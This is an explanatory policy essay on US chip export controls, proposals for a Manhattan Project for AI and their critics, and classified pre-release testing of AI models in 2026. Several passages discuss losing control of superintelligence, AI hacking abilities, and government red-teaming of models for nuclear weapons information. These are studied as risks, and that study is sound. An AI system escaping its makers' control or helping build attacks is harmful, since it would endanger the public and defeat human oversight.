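People who remember CSET as restraining the AI race usually cite its early research, which partly supports them. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) checked claims that China's government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. They used grant records and calls for proposals to estimate how much of China's published science budget went to AI. Their estimate for 2018 was a few billion dollars, roughly what the US government planned to spend in 2020. They had only "low to moderate confidence" in this figure, largely because China's military budget is secret, but were more confident in ruling out tens of billions.

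CSET's estimate of China's spending on AI research was much lower than figures then circulating in the American military. A speaker at a US Air Force event had forecast at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. CSET published its estimate in the same month as its paper on keeping the American lead in AI chips, so its researchers evidently thought both that people exaggerated China's spending and that the US should stay ahead.

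CSET later published a less reassuring finding. Its researchers examined more than 18,300 contracts awarded by the Chinese military and concluded that it might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. This does not contradict the 2019 paper, which covered mainly civilian research. CSET probably would not have published both findings if it had simply wanted to calm or alarm Washington.

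In CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, Carrick Flynn warned that controls could backfire if China replaced imports with its own products and the US and its allies lost their advantage in the supply chain. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025, in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, that most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon, although she came from the AI safety community. Fear of AGI therefore seems an unlikely motive for CSET's chip work as a whole, though it may have motivated some of the people who left for the White House.

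### What were the chip controls for?

Toner told Wiblin there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the purpose of the controls. Wiblin called the strategy "muddled" in his summary of the interview. Officials first justified the controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses. Toner pointed out that a drone uses a small chip, not the large ones that fill data centers, and that software for recognizing faces or speech doesn't need a giant cluster. The argument then became that China must not build the most advanced AI, which Toner thinks makes the most sense. Under Trump, the aim became selling more American chips. Toner blames the confusion partly on Washington's consensus against China, which let people support a policy without saying what it was supposed to achieve.

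Chhabra came close to confirming this in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025. He said language models were "a big focus" in 2022, but people found it easiest to understand that the chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or design weapons. He added that this work doesn't need enough chips for export controls to really affect it. Buchanan insists that the official justification was "completely true" and that the policy made sense without any belief in AGI. Both accounts can be right, because the official justification could be true and still be a minor reason for the controls.

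| Speaker | When | Purpose given for the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, at CSET | January 2021 | Keep chips from China's military, surveillance and weapons programs, and from unsafe AI developers |
| Biden officials, as Buchanan recalls | 2022 | Hinder work on nuclear weapons and codes |
| Chhabra, looking back | 2025 | Hinder weapons work, and with it the development of language models |
| Sullivan | 2025 | Keep the strategic, military and intelligence advantages of frontier AI |
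| Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan | 2025 | Win the economic competition |

Only Khan's paper, written before he entered government, includes unsafe AI development among the reasons for chip export controls. Ball told The Wire China that the military justification was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He had no part in writing the 2022 rule, so his remark is an opinion about its effect and not evidence of its intent.

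The White House also showed little interest in trading the controls for safety commitments from China. Someone who saw them mainly as protection against dangerous AI might have offered to relax them if China accepted limits on its most advanced models. Sullivan said they "should not be up for negotiation". Trump did negotiate over them, but he sought money and rare earths.

Buchanan said that the best defense of the controls is that they buy time, and that the US gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. Aschenbrenner wanted to use a lead to make AI safe, while Buchanan mainly worried that American military and intelligence agencies would be slow to adopt AI, as Britain and France had failed to make good use of the tank after inventing it. Biden did use some of the time for safety in his 2023 executive order, but nothing in the order depended on China having fewer chips.

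### What the controls had done by 2026

China still lags well behind in hardware. David Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council until Trump fired him in April 2025, wrote for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, and says Huawei's newest chip still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith supports the controls, but his comparison uses published specifications and product plans that anyone can check.

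The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap between their chips. Toner put it at about nine months in September 2025 and thought it might be longer. Almost a year later, Chhabra estimated six to nine months. Both estimates are rough, but nothing suggests that the model gap has grown along with the chip gap. Chhabra asks in response where China would be if it had the chips as well as its engineers and electricity. That is the right question, but nobody can observe the answer.

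DeepSeek's success, the standard example for people who think the controls failed, is mostly evidence of gaps in them. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips that it had stockpiled before October 2022. It trained R1, the model that later shook investors, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fall just within the 2022 limits. The Commerce Department did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Buchanan wishes the administration had used the 2023 performance limit from the start and had restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, before 2024.

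The controls on chipmaking equipment, which Toner considers the better policy, were weaker in practice than the controls on chips. China's purchases of the equipment roughly doubled after 2022, according to Buchanan's interviewer, Jordan Schneider. Buchanan said a more aggressive policy would have banned sales of the equipment to China outright, as the US did with chips, without waiting to persuade the Netherlands and Japan. Those two governments agreed in January 2023 to impose their own controls, but these remained looser than the American ones. Toner thinks the constant argument over chips drew attention away from the equipment.

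Chinese developers adapted to having fewer chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often programmers copied open-source language model projects to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the US. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models. These changes cannot be attributed to the controls alone, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after them and China's government had encouraged open-source software for years. Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

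For the AI risk field, the most troubling side effect of the export controls may be that they encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way, so anyone can download them, and Jin and colleagues found that American developers and company researchers use them too. Nobody can recall published weights or stop users from removing a model's safeguards. If the controls did encourage these releases, they made misuse harder to prevent, even as they kept the largest training runs out of China's reach.

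The controls have also loosened. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule from Biden's last days that would have governed AI chip sales worldwide. In August it reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. China's government soon told companies not to buy the chip, which Toner suspected was a bargaining position. Trump also said he might allow sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip. Khan objected that Chinese companies could simply buy more of them, and that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

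### What the controls say about the recruits

Chhabra, Buchanan and Matheny came to the White House from different backgrounds and all supported the controls, so which background produced the policy cannot be inferred from the policy itself. Someone might want to keep advanced chips out of China because they fear the Chinese military or because they fear a reckless race to AGI.

The veterans' influence is easier to see in the timing and target of the controls. Trump's first administration had already begun restricting Chinese technology companies, and Republicans in Congress wanted stricter controls than Biden's, so some further restrictions were likely regardless of who worked in the White House. But a ban on selling AI chips to all of China, a month before ChatGPT's release, would have been much less likely without a group that already believed computing power was central to AI progress.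 That belief came from AI research rather than from the veterans' time at the Pentagon.

Khan is the most useful case for the claim that institutions change people. At CSET he wanted civilian chip sales to continue, but in the White House he helped design a policy that stopped them. Working in government may have made him more hawkish. He may also have still preferred narrower controls and lost the argument, or the progress of language models in 2021 and 2022 may have changed his mind, since it is hard to restrict chips to peaceful uses when they can train a model for any purpose. His public statements do not settle which explanation is right.

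## Who proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, and who opposed it?

Chip controls are meant to slow China down, whereas a Manhattan Project for AI would be a government-funded and government-directed effort to get the United States to AGI or superintelligence first. No veteran recruited into AI risk work wrote any of the best-known proposals, though critics often treat the idea as a result of security people entering AI policy. A former OpenAI researcher wrote the proposal that made the idea famous, and the most official one came from a commission that Congress created in 2000 to study China.

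### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner came to the subject from safety research. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI program by 2027 or 2028. He compares this to the response to Covid-19, which American officials dismissed until March 2020. Within weeks, Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI companies, to change minds in Washington just as quickly.

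In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not think the military has to employ the researchers.

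He gives four reasons why private companies cannot do the job. They cannot protect their model weights against the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. Their chief executives should not personally command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competition could push them to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI is improving itself. Only a government can enforce rules on other countries afterwards.

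Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting the Project, not recommending it. This is hard to accept, because most of the chapter argues that the government ought to take over, and he calls the Project the only sane option. His forecast is half right so far, since the US government now has a say in when companies release their strongest models, but the companies remain rivals.

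### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations, the first of which was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

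The idea came from Michael Kuiken, one of the 12 commissioners, who told Axios (2025) that he had proposed it to his colleagues. Kuiken spent more than a decade on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and then became national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Axios (2024) reported that he left for the private sector in May 2024, when he already had his seat on the commission. The commission's page *Michael Kuiken* now lists him as a member of Anthropic's national security advisory council, which Anthropic created nine months after the commission made its recommendation.

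All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it covered subjects ranging from Taiwan to unsafe consumer goods over hundreds of pages, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

A freelance journalist who covers AI searched the 793-page report for evidence to support its claim about China and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend racing for it. The journalist also found elementary mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. The commission also defined AGI inconsistently, both as AI that is as good as people at every mental task and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds, which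 are very different targets for a national program. One reader objected that such mistakes matter little if AGI is close. The objection is fair for the product names, but less so for the missing evidence on China, which was the reason for the program.

The commission also receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a secret annex, so it may have known more than it published. But Kuiken's account suggests this information was probably not decisive. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. A problem with this precautionary argument is that someone who accepts it would still want the program even if the agencies reported that China was not racing.

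Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". In the terms of securitization theory, he answered a question about a threat to humanity as if it were about a threat to the nation.

How the idea reached Kuiken is not documented. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wide audience. The Harrises, neither of whom has had a security career, spent a year studying what a national project would need. They warn that setting one up and securing it would not be easy, and they believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading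 American AI company.

### The Genesis Mission

Congress has not created the program the commission wanted. The closest thing to an official successor is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

The Genesis Mission otherwise has little in common with the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads it from the Energy Department, used to run IBM's research division. The department invited researchers to apply for funding, received applications from all 50 states, and in July announced nearly 300 winning projects in energy, basic science and national security (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects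 Selected*, 2026). The final count for the first year was 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

The money goes to using AI in research, not to building one system ahead of China, although the phrase "Super Intelligence for science" in that announcement suggests a crash program. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reports that several agencies are contributing. Five billion dollars is a large science budget, but Aschenbrenner expected trillions, and the original Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in today's money. The main controversy so far is about budgets, and Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis.

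People also use the comparison for something almost opposite to a race. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Anyone who supports or opposes "a Manhattan Project for AI" therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

### The scientists who urged the first one

Aschenbrenner draws on the history of the atomic bomb, which is a useful guide to what people proposing a Manhattan Project for AI can expect. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared a German bomb, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government formed a committee, which took months to give Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments. British scientists concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the full American effort began that December.

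Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready, and the target became Japan. In June a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place first. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using it on Japan without first warning the country and giving it a chance to surrender. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

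The scientists disagreed among themselves about using the atomic bomb, so the government did not simply overrule them. A panel that included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer advised that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. But Szilard, who had done more than almost anyone to get the program started, had no way to influence its purpose by 1945. Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly because he thinks it would take safety more seriously than companies do, but he would have no more power than Szilard had to make sure that it did.

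### Deterrence instead of a crash program

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the best-known rejection of a Manhattan Project for AI in March 2025. None of them had a career in government security, and Schmidt and Wang had both helped spread the framing of AI as a race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a US bid for superintelligence would fail because rivals would act to stop it. China would notice the vast data centers and understand that it might soon be at America's mercy. It could then spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The US could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed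 in return. They think the standoff already roughly exists and want governments to stabilize it, for example by making clear which steps would provoke which responses and by building data centers far from cities.

The nuclear analogy has a weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens to answer an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Here the threat is to answer research, so a government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's training run was meant to produce an ordinary commercial model or was a bid for domination. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". Both sides could misjudge who was ahead, and each might enter a crisis believing it would win.

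RAND, run by Jason Matheny, one of the AI risk field's most prominent recruits, has published arguments from both camps. In 2025, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr expressed doubts about the deterrence scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A RAND collection from the same year includes an essay by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, titled "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster", and one by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and former Air Force officer, on how developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable.

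### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman, who had earlier criticized Aschenbrenner's framing, argue against racing to superintelligence while accepting two of its supporters' assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires AI that can defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care above all about survival. There would be no reason for a crash program without these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that even with them, a program would face three dangers in turn.

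As Futerman had argued against Aschenbrenner, a rival that expects superintelligence to be decisive has a strong reason to attack first. China or Russia might gamble that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories would not lead to all-out war. The US could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race. If they did not understand the stakes, the US would have nobody to race against. Keeping construction on this scale secret is implausible. A rival that expects to win must be very close behind, which leaves the US no time to spend on safety. Guarding the model weights well would not remove the danger, because a rival that could not steal them would have more reason to attack.

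A system that could overwhelm the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. The case for racing assumes a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which would leave the makers little time to develop safeguards, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail.

Whoever controlled the AI system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power, but that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. These protections depend on people who can refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman reply that to play the same role, an AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and that designers working quickly and in secret are unlikely to get this right.

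They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. They illustrate this with made-up scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If American officials think China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the US on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with quite imperfect inspections.

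The argument depends on the score of 2 for winning alone. Someone like Kuiken, who trusts the American government with AGI, would give a higher score. At 9, the US should hold back only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, racing is better whatever China does, and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, which is how the RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modeled the race in 2025. Katzke and Futerman can justify a low score only if the three dangers are likely, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

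*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It adds limited independent support for that argument, because Leonard Dung contributed to both this paper and Rendall's, and both groups had read Katzke and Futerman. No model can determine how much a government would value winning.

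### Would a rival really attack?

The weakest step in the trap argument is the claim that a rival would use force. Mutual assured malfunction, the deterrence scheme, depends on the same claim. If China would not attack, an American program would face one less danger, and the scheme would deter nobody.

Rendall and colleagues share most of Katzke and Futerman's conclusions but doubt this one. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a program for long, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the US, both nuclear-armed, going to war over activity that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence may not provide the decisive advantage that the argument assumes.

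History mostly supports these doubts. From 1945 to 1949 the US had the only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own, but it did not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the US struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could answer with a nuclear weapon. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But real leaders, unlike players in such a game, would have to be convinced that the technology is decisive.

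Katzke and Futerman would answer that if China is unaware of the stakes, the US has no reason to race. But a government can take AI seriously enough to spend heavily on it, and perhaps eventually reach superintelligence, without being sure enough of its importance to bomb a nuclear power. Judging by the public record, Beijing's position is close to this. An American official could reasonably expect to beat such a rival without provoking an attack.

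This official would be right for a while. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes much more likely once a rival's AI is evidently improving itself very quickly, and they note that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The danger of war would therefore be low when Congress funded the program and high when the program was about to succeed. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to start.

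The risks of losing control of AI and concentrating power do not depend on what China believes, so they are reasons to oppose a crash program even if nobody ever attacks. Rendall and colleagues make loss of control their central objection. They also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan could work after an American victory in the race, because Washington would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They warn that long before superintelligence, a race may lead governments to hand more nuclear decisions to machines to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for retaliating if its leaders were killed.

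Katzke and Futerman's argument that the trap exists is more convincing than their way out of it, a ban on superintelligence projects. They think inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would play no part in the wider economy. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could change this. The distinction was already doubtful by late 2026, when private companies were selling their most capable models to businesses and using them to help build the next ones. Inspectors would have to look for a secret program among data centers that also serve ordinary customers.

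## What classification and clearances do to AI risk work

Secrecy reached AI risk work without a government crash program to build superintelligence, which would be secret from the start. By the autumn of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was responsible for deciding which American AI models needed a government review before release. It decides using a test that almost nobody outside government may see. Much of this kind of secrecy comes from laws older than the AI risk field or from choices that companies and politicians made, though critics of hiring national security professionals tend to blame the recruits.

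### How the secrecy system works

American officials sort secrets by the harm that disclosure could do. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, disclosing "Confidential" information could damage national security, disclosing "Secret" information could cause serious damage, and disclosing "Top Secret" information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Agencies put the most sensitive intelligence, such as anything that might expose a source, into compartments with their own access lists. A clearance makes someone eligible to see information at a given level, but the holder also needs a reason to see each item, which officials call "need to know". Even a general with a Top Secret clearance cannot read every Top Secret document.

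Applicants for a clearance need a sponsor, usually their employer. They fill in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. A Top Secret clearance commonly takes many months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. Cleared staff read compartmented material in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. They leave their phones outside, work on computers that are not connected to the internet and cannot take their notes home.

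Obama's order also lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model is normally free to publish the finding. The order bars officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, although outsiders can seldom tell whether officials have broken this rule.

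Nuclear weapons are an exception because, since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has covered all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, even if the person who works it out has never had anything to do with the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the principle. The question arises again with language models, which might also piece together a weapon design from public text.

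Some people have suggested treating advanced AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear research. To enforce that, the government would have to stop scientists from publishing their own work, and American courts rarely let officials block publication in advance.

Anyone given access to compartmented intelligence must agree to submit writing that touches on it for government review before publication, even after they leave government. The CIA and the Pentagon have similar rules. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped the review for his 1977 book on the fall of Saigon. The government did not argue that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still ordered him to hand over his earnings from it. Five former officials challenged the review system in 2019, and a federal appeals court rejected their case two years later.

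Many of the veterans who now write on AI policy must have signed agreements to submit their writing for government review before publication. Review can take 30 working days and often takes longer, so an analyst who wants to comment on a new order the same week may have to leave out anything that needs clearing. The duty also covers leaked information. If a newspaper printed the NSA's threshold for reviewing AI models, commentators without clearances could discuss it freely, while a former NSA official would have to ask permission or stay quiet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who never worked in government, could publish a long essay on espionage and superweapons without submitting it for review.

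Prepublication review covers classified information and is not supposed to restrict opinions. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, was still able to publish an attack on the framing of AI as a race in January 2026. The main drawback of review is probably that the people who know most publish more slowly and in less detail.

### Classified testing before 2026

Secret testing of AI models began with nuclear weapons, where secrecy is hardest to avoid. In April 2024 Anthropic started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts tried to get weapons information from Anthropic's Claude model in a Top Secret setting. Anthropic could not have run this test alone. Its staff could ask Claude how to build part of a bomb, but only someone with a nuclear clearance could judge whether the answer was right, and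 telling an uncleared employee that it was right would itself reveal a secret.

The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's uncleared safety staff to see and use it. Anthropic then built a filter and reported in August 2025 that it had distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The company offered to share the approach with other companies. Outsiders can't check whether the list omits something important, but an open project probably couldn't have written it.

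In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of AI models among agencies. The civilian AI Safety Institute would run unclassified tests, the NSA would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also oversees a group of testers from several agencies. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, notes that the administration did not disclose its agreements with the companies whose models this group would test.

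Civilian testing of AI models was never fully public. CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, some of which were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It published only a handful of reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

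### The rules of 2026

Classified testing became part of how companies release their products because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. President Trump responded to Mythos on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified measure of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials, who share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

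A company may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license.

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI to the military and intelligence agencies quickly. It calls for a classified annex and for standard methods of testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". It also directs defense, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include sharing intelligence on threats, staging joint attacks on AI systems and helping to vet staff.

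CAISI, the civilian testing unit, then stopped publishing its reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that officials, worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, told CAISI to pause the reports while they put the June order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share the results within government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

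By early August officials had finished the voluntary framework explaining the review process to companies. Trump's order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

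Some of the framework's content has leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or the risks. During the review, companies and officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which makes the review more realistic but leaves little time to make changes.

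Companies and the White House settled the remaining safety measures in private. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, while many details stayed confidential. Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had shared an unreleased model.

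*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, called the framework a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

| Document or finding | Who could see it in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive order and memorandum | Anyone |
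| Test of hacking ability, and the threshold | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Annex to the memorandum | Cleared officials |
| Voluntary framework | Officials and invited companies, although it is not classified |
| List of trusted partners | No public list |
| CAISI's evaluations of American models | Officials, and probably the company concerned |
| CAISI's evaluations of some Chinese open-weight models | Anyone |

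Americans can learn more from their own government about the hacking skill of Chinese models than of American ones. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST's list of the center's publications shows assessments of Chinese models after the June pause but none of an American model. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the best American models. CAISI also reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how many stages of building a working attack a model can complete.

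Part of this is sensible, since anyone can download the Chinese models and test them. But the missing results include more than dangerous details. In *Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Khanna (2026) complained that the center no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate content, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

### One finding, two routes

Suppose a tester discovers that an unreleased American model can find an unknown flaw in the software that controls pumps at water utilities and write a working attack. The table follows this finding through an open and a classified process.

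| Step | Open route | Classified route |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An outside group that tests models for the company | NSA staff, during the 30 days before release |
| First warning | The AI company and the maker of the pump software | Cleared officials, who tell the AI company what they judge appropriate |
| Checking | A second group, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, repeats the test | Other agencies with a need to know |
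| Fixing the software | The maker has an agreed period, often 90 days, to write a patch | Officials first decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying |
| Fixing the model | Any of the company's engineers can work from the full result | Cleared employees pass on what they may to engineers without clearances |
| Warning everyone else | Rival AI companies, utilities, legislators and foreign governments read the report | Utilities get an alert that may omit the cause, and Congress's intelligence committees may get a briefing |

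Careful testers who publish openly release the score and the method but withhold the attack itself. Hostile hackers can still learn from the report what such models can do, and water utilities are slow to install patches. The NSA may also know something that no outside tester could, such as that a foreign intelligence service is already using the flaw, which would make the patch urgent.

The most delicate decision on the classified route is whether to warn the maker of the pump software. Under a policy that the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of a warning against the intelligence they could gain by staying silent. Trump's June order favors warning, because it also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. But the NSA gains from unknown flaws, and the public would not learn what officials decided in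 a particular case.

Classifying a finding that a model is dangerous would most affect the AI companies that did not make the model. The leading companies' models tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other, so an open report would prompt each company to run the same test. If the finding is classified, a rival learns of the danger only if officials choose to warn it or test its own model, and developers of open-weight models are outside the framework altogether.

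If the model's answer concerned a warhead instead of a pump, an outside tester could not tell whether the design was correct, and could break the law by publishing either the design or a judgment of it.

### Secret tests, results and rules

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests that need secret data, such as those for nuclear risk. Keeping any test's questions off the internet also helps, because a model that saw them in training will score better than it should. A Semafor columnist argued that early access could give the government a useful head start in cyberattack and cyberdefense, which it would want to keep private anyway. Officials are also more likely to tell a company which foreign service is targeting it if the person they are telling has a clearance.

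Few critics dispute these points. Samuel Hammond, the economist who once called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, suggested that the NSA write its own secret test and run it on any model submitted through a portal open to everyone. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post that quotes Hammond, accepts that some tests should stay confidential so that companies cannot train for them, but says that keeping the results and overall structure secret is much more dangerous, "for little gain". That seems right, because hiding the questions is enough to get most of the benefits of secrecy, while most of the harm comes from hiding the results and the rules.

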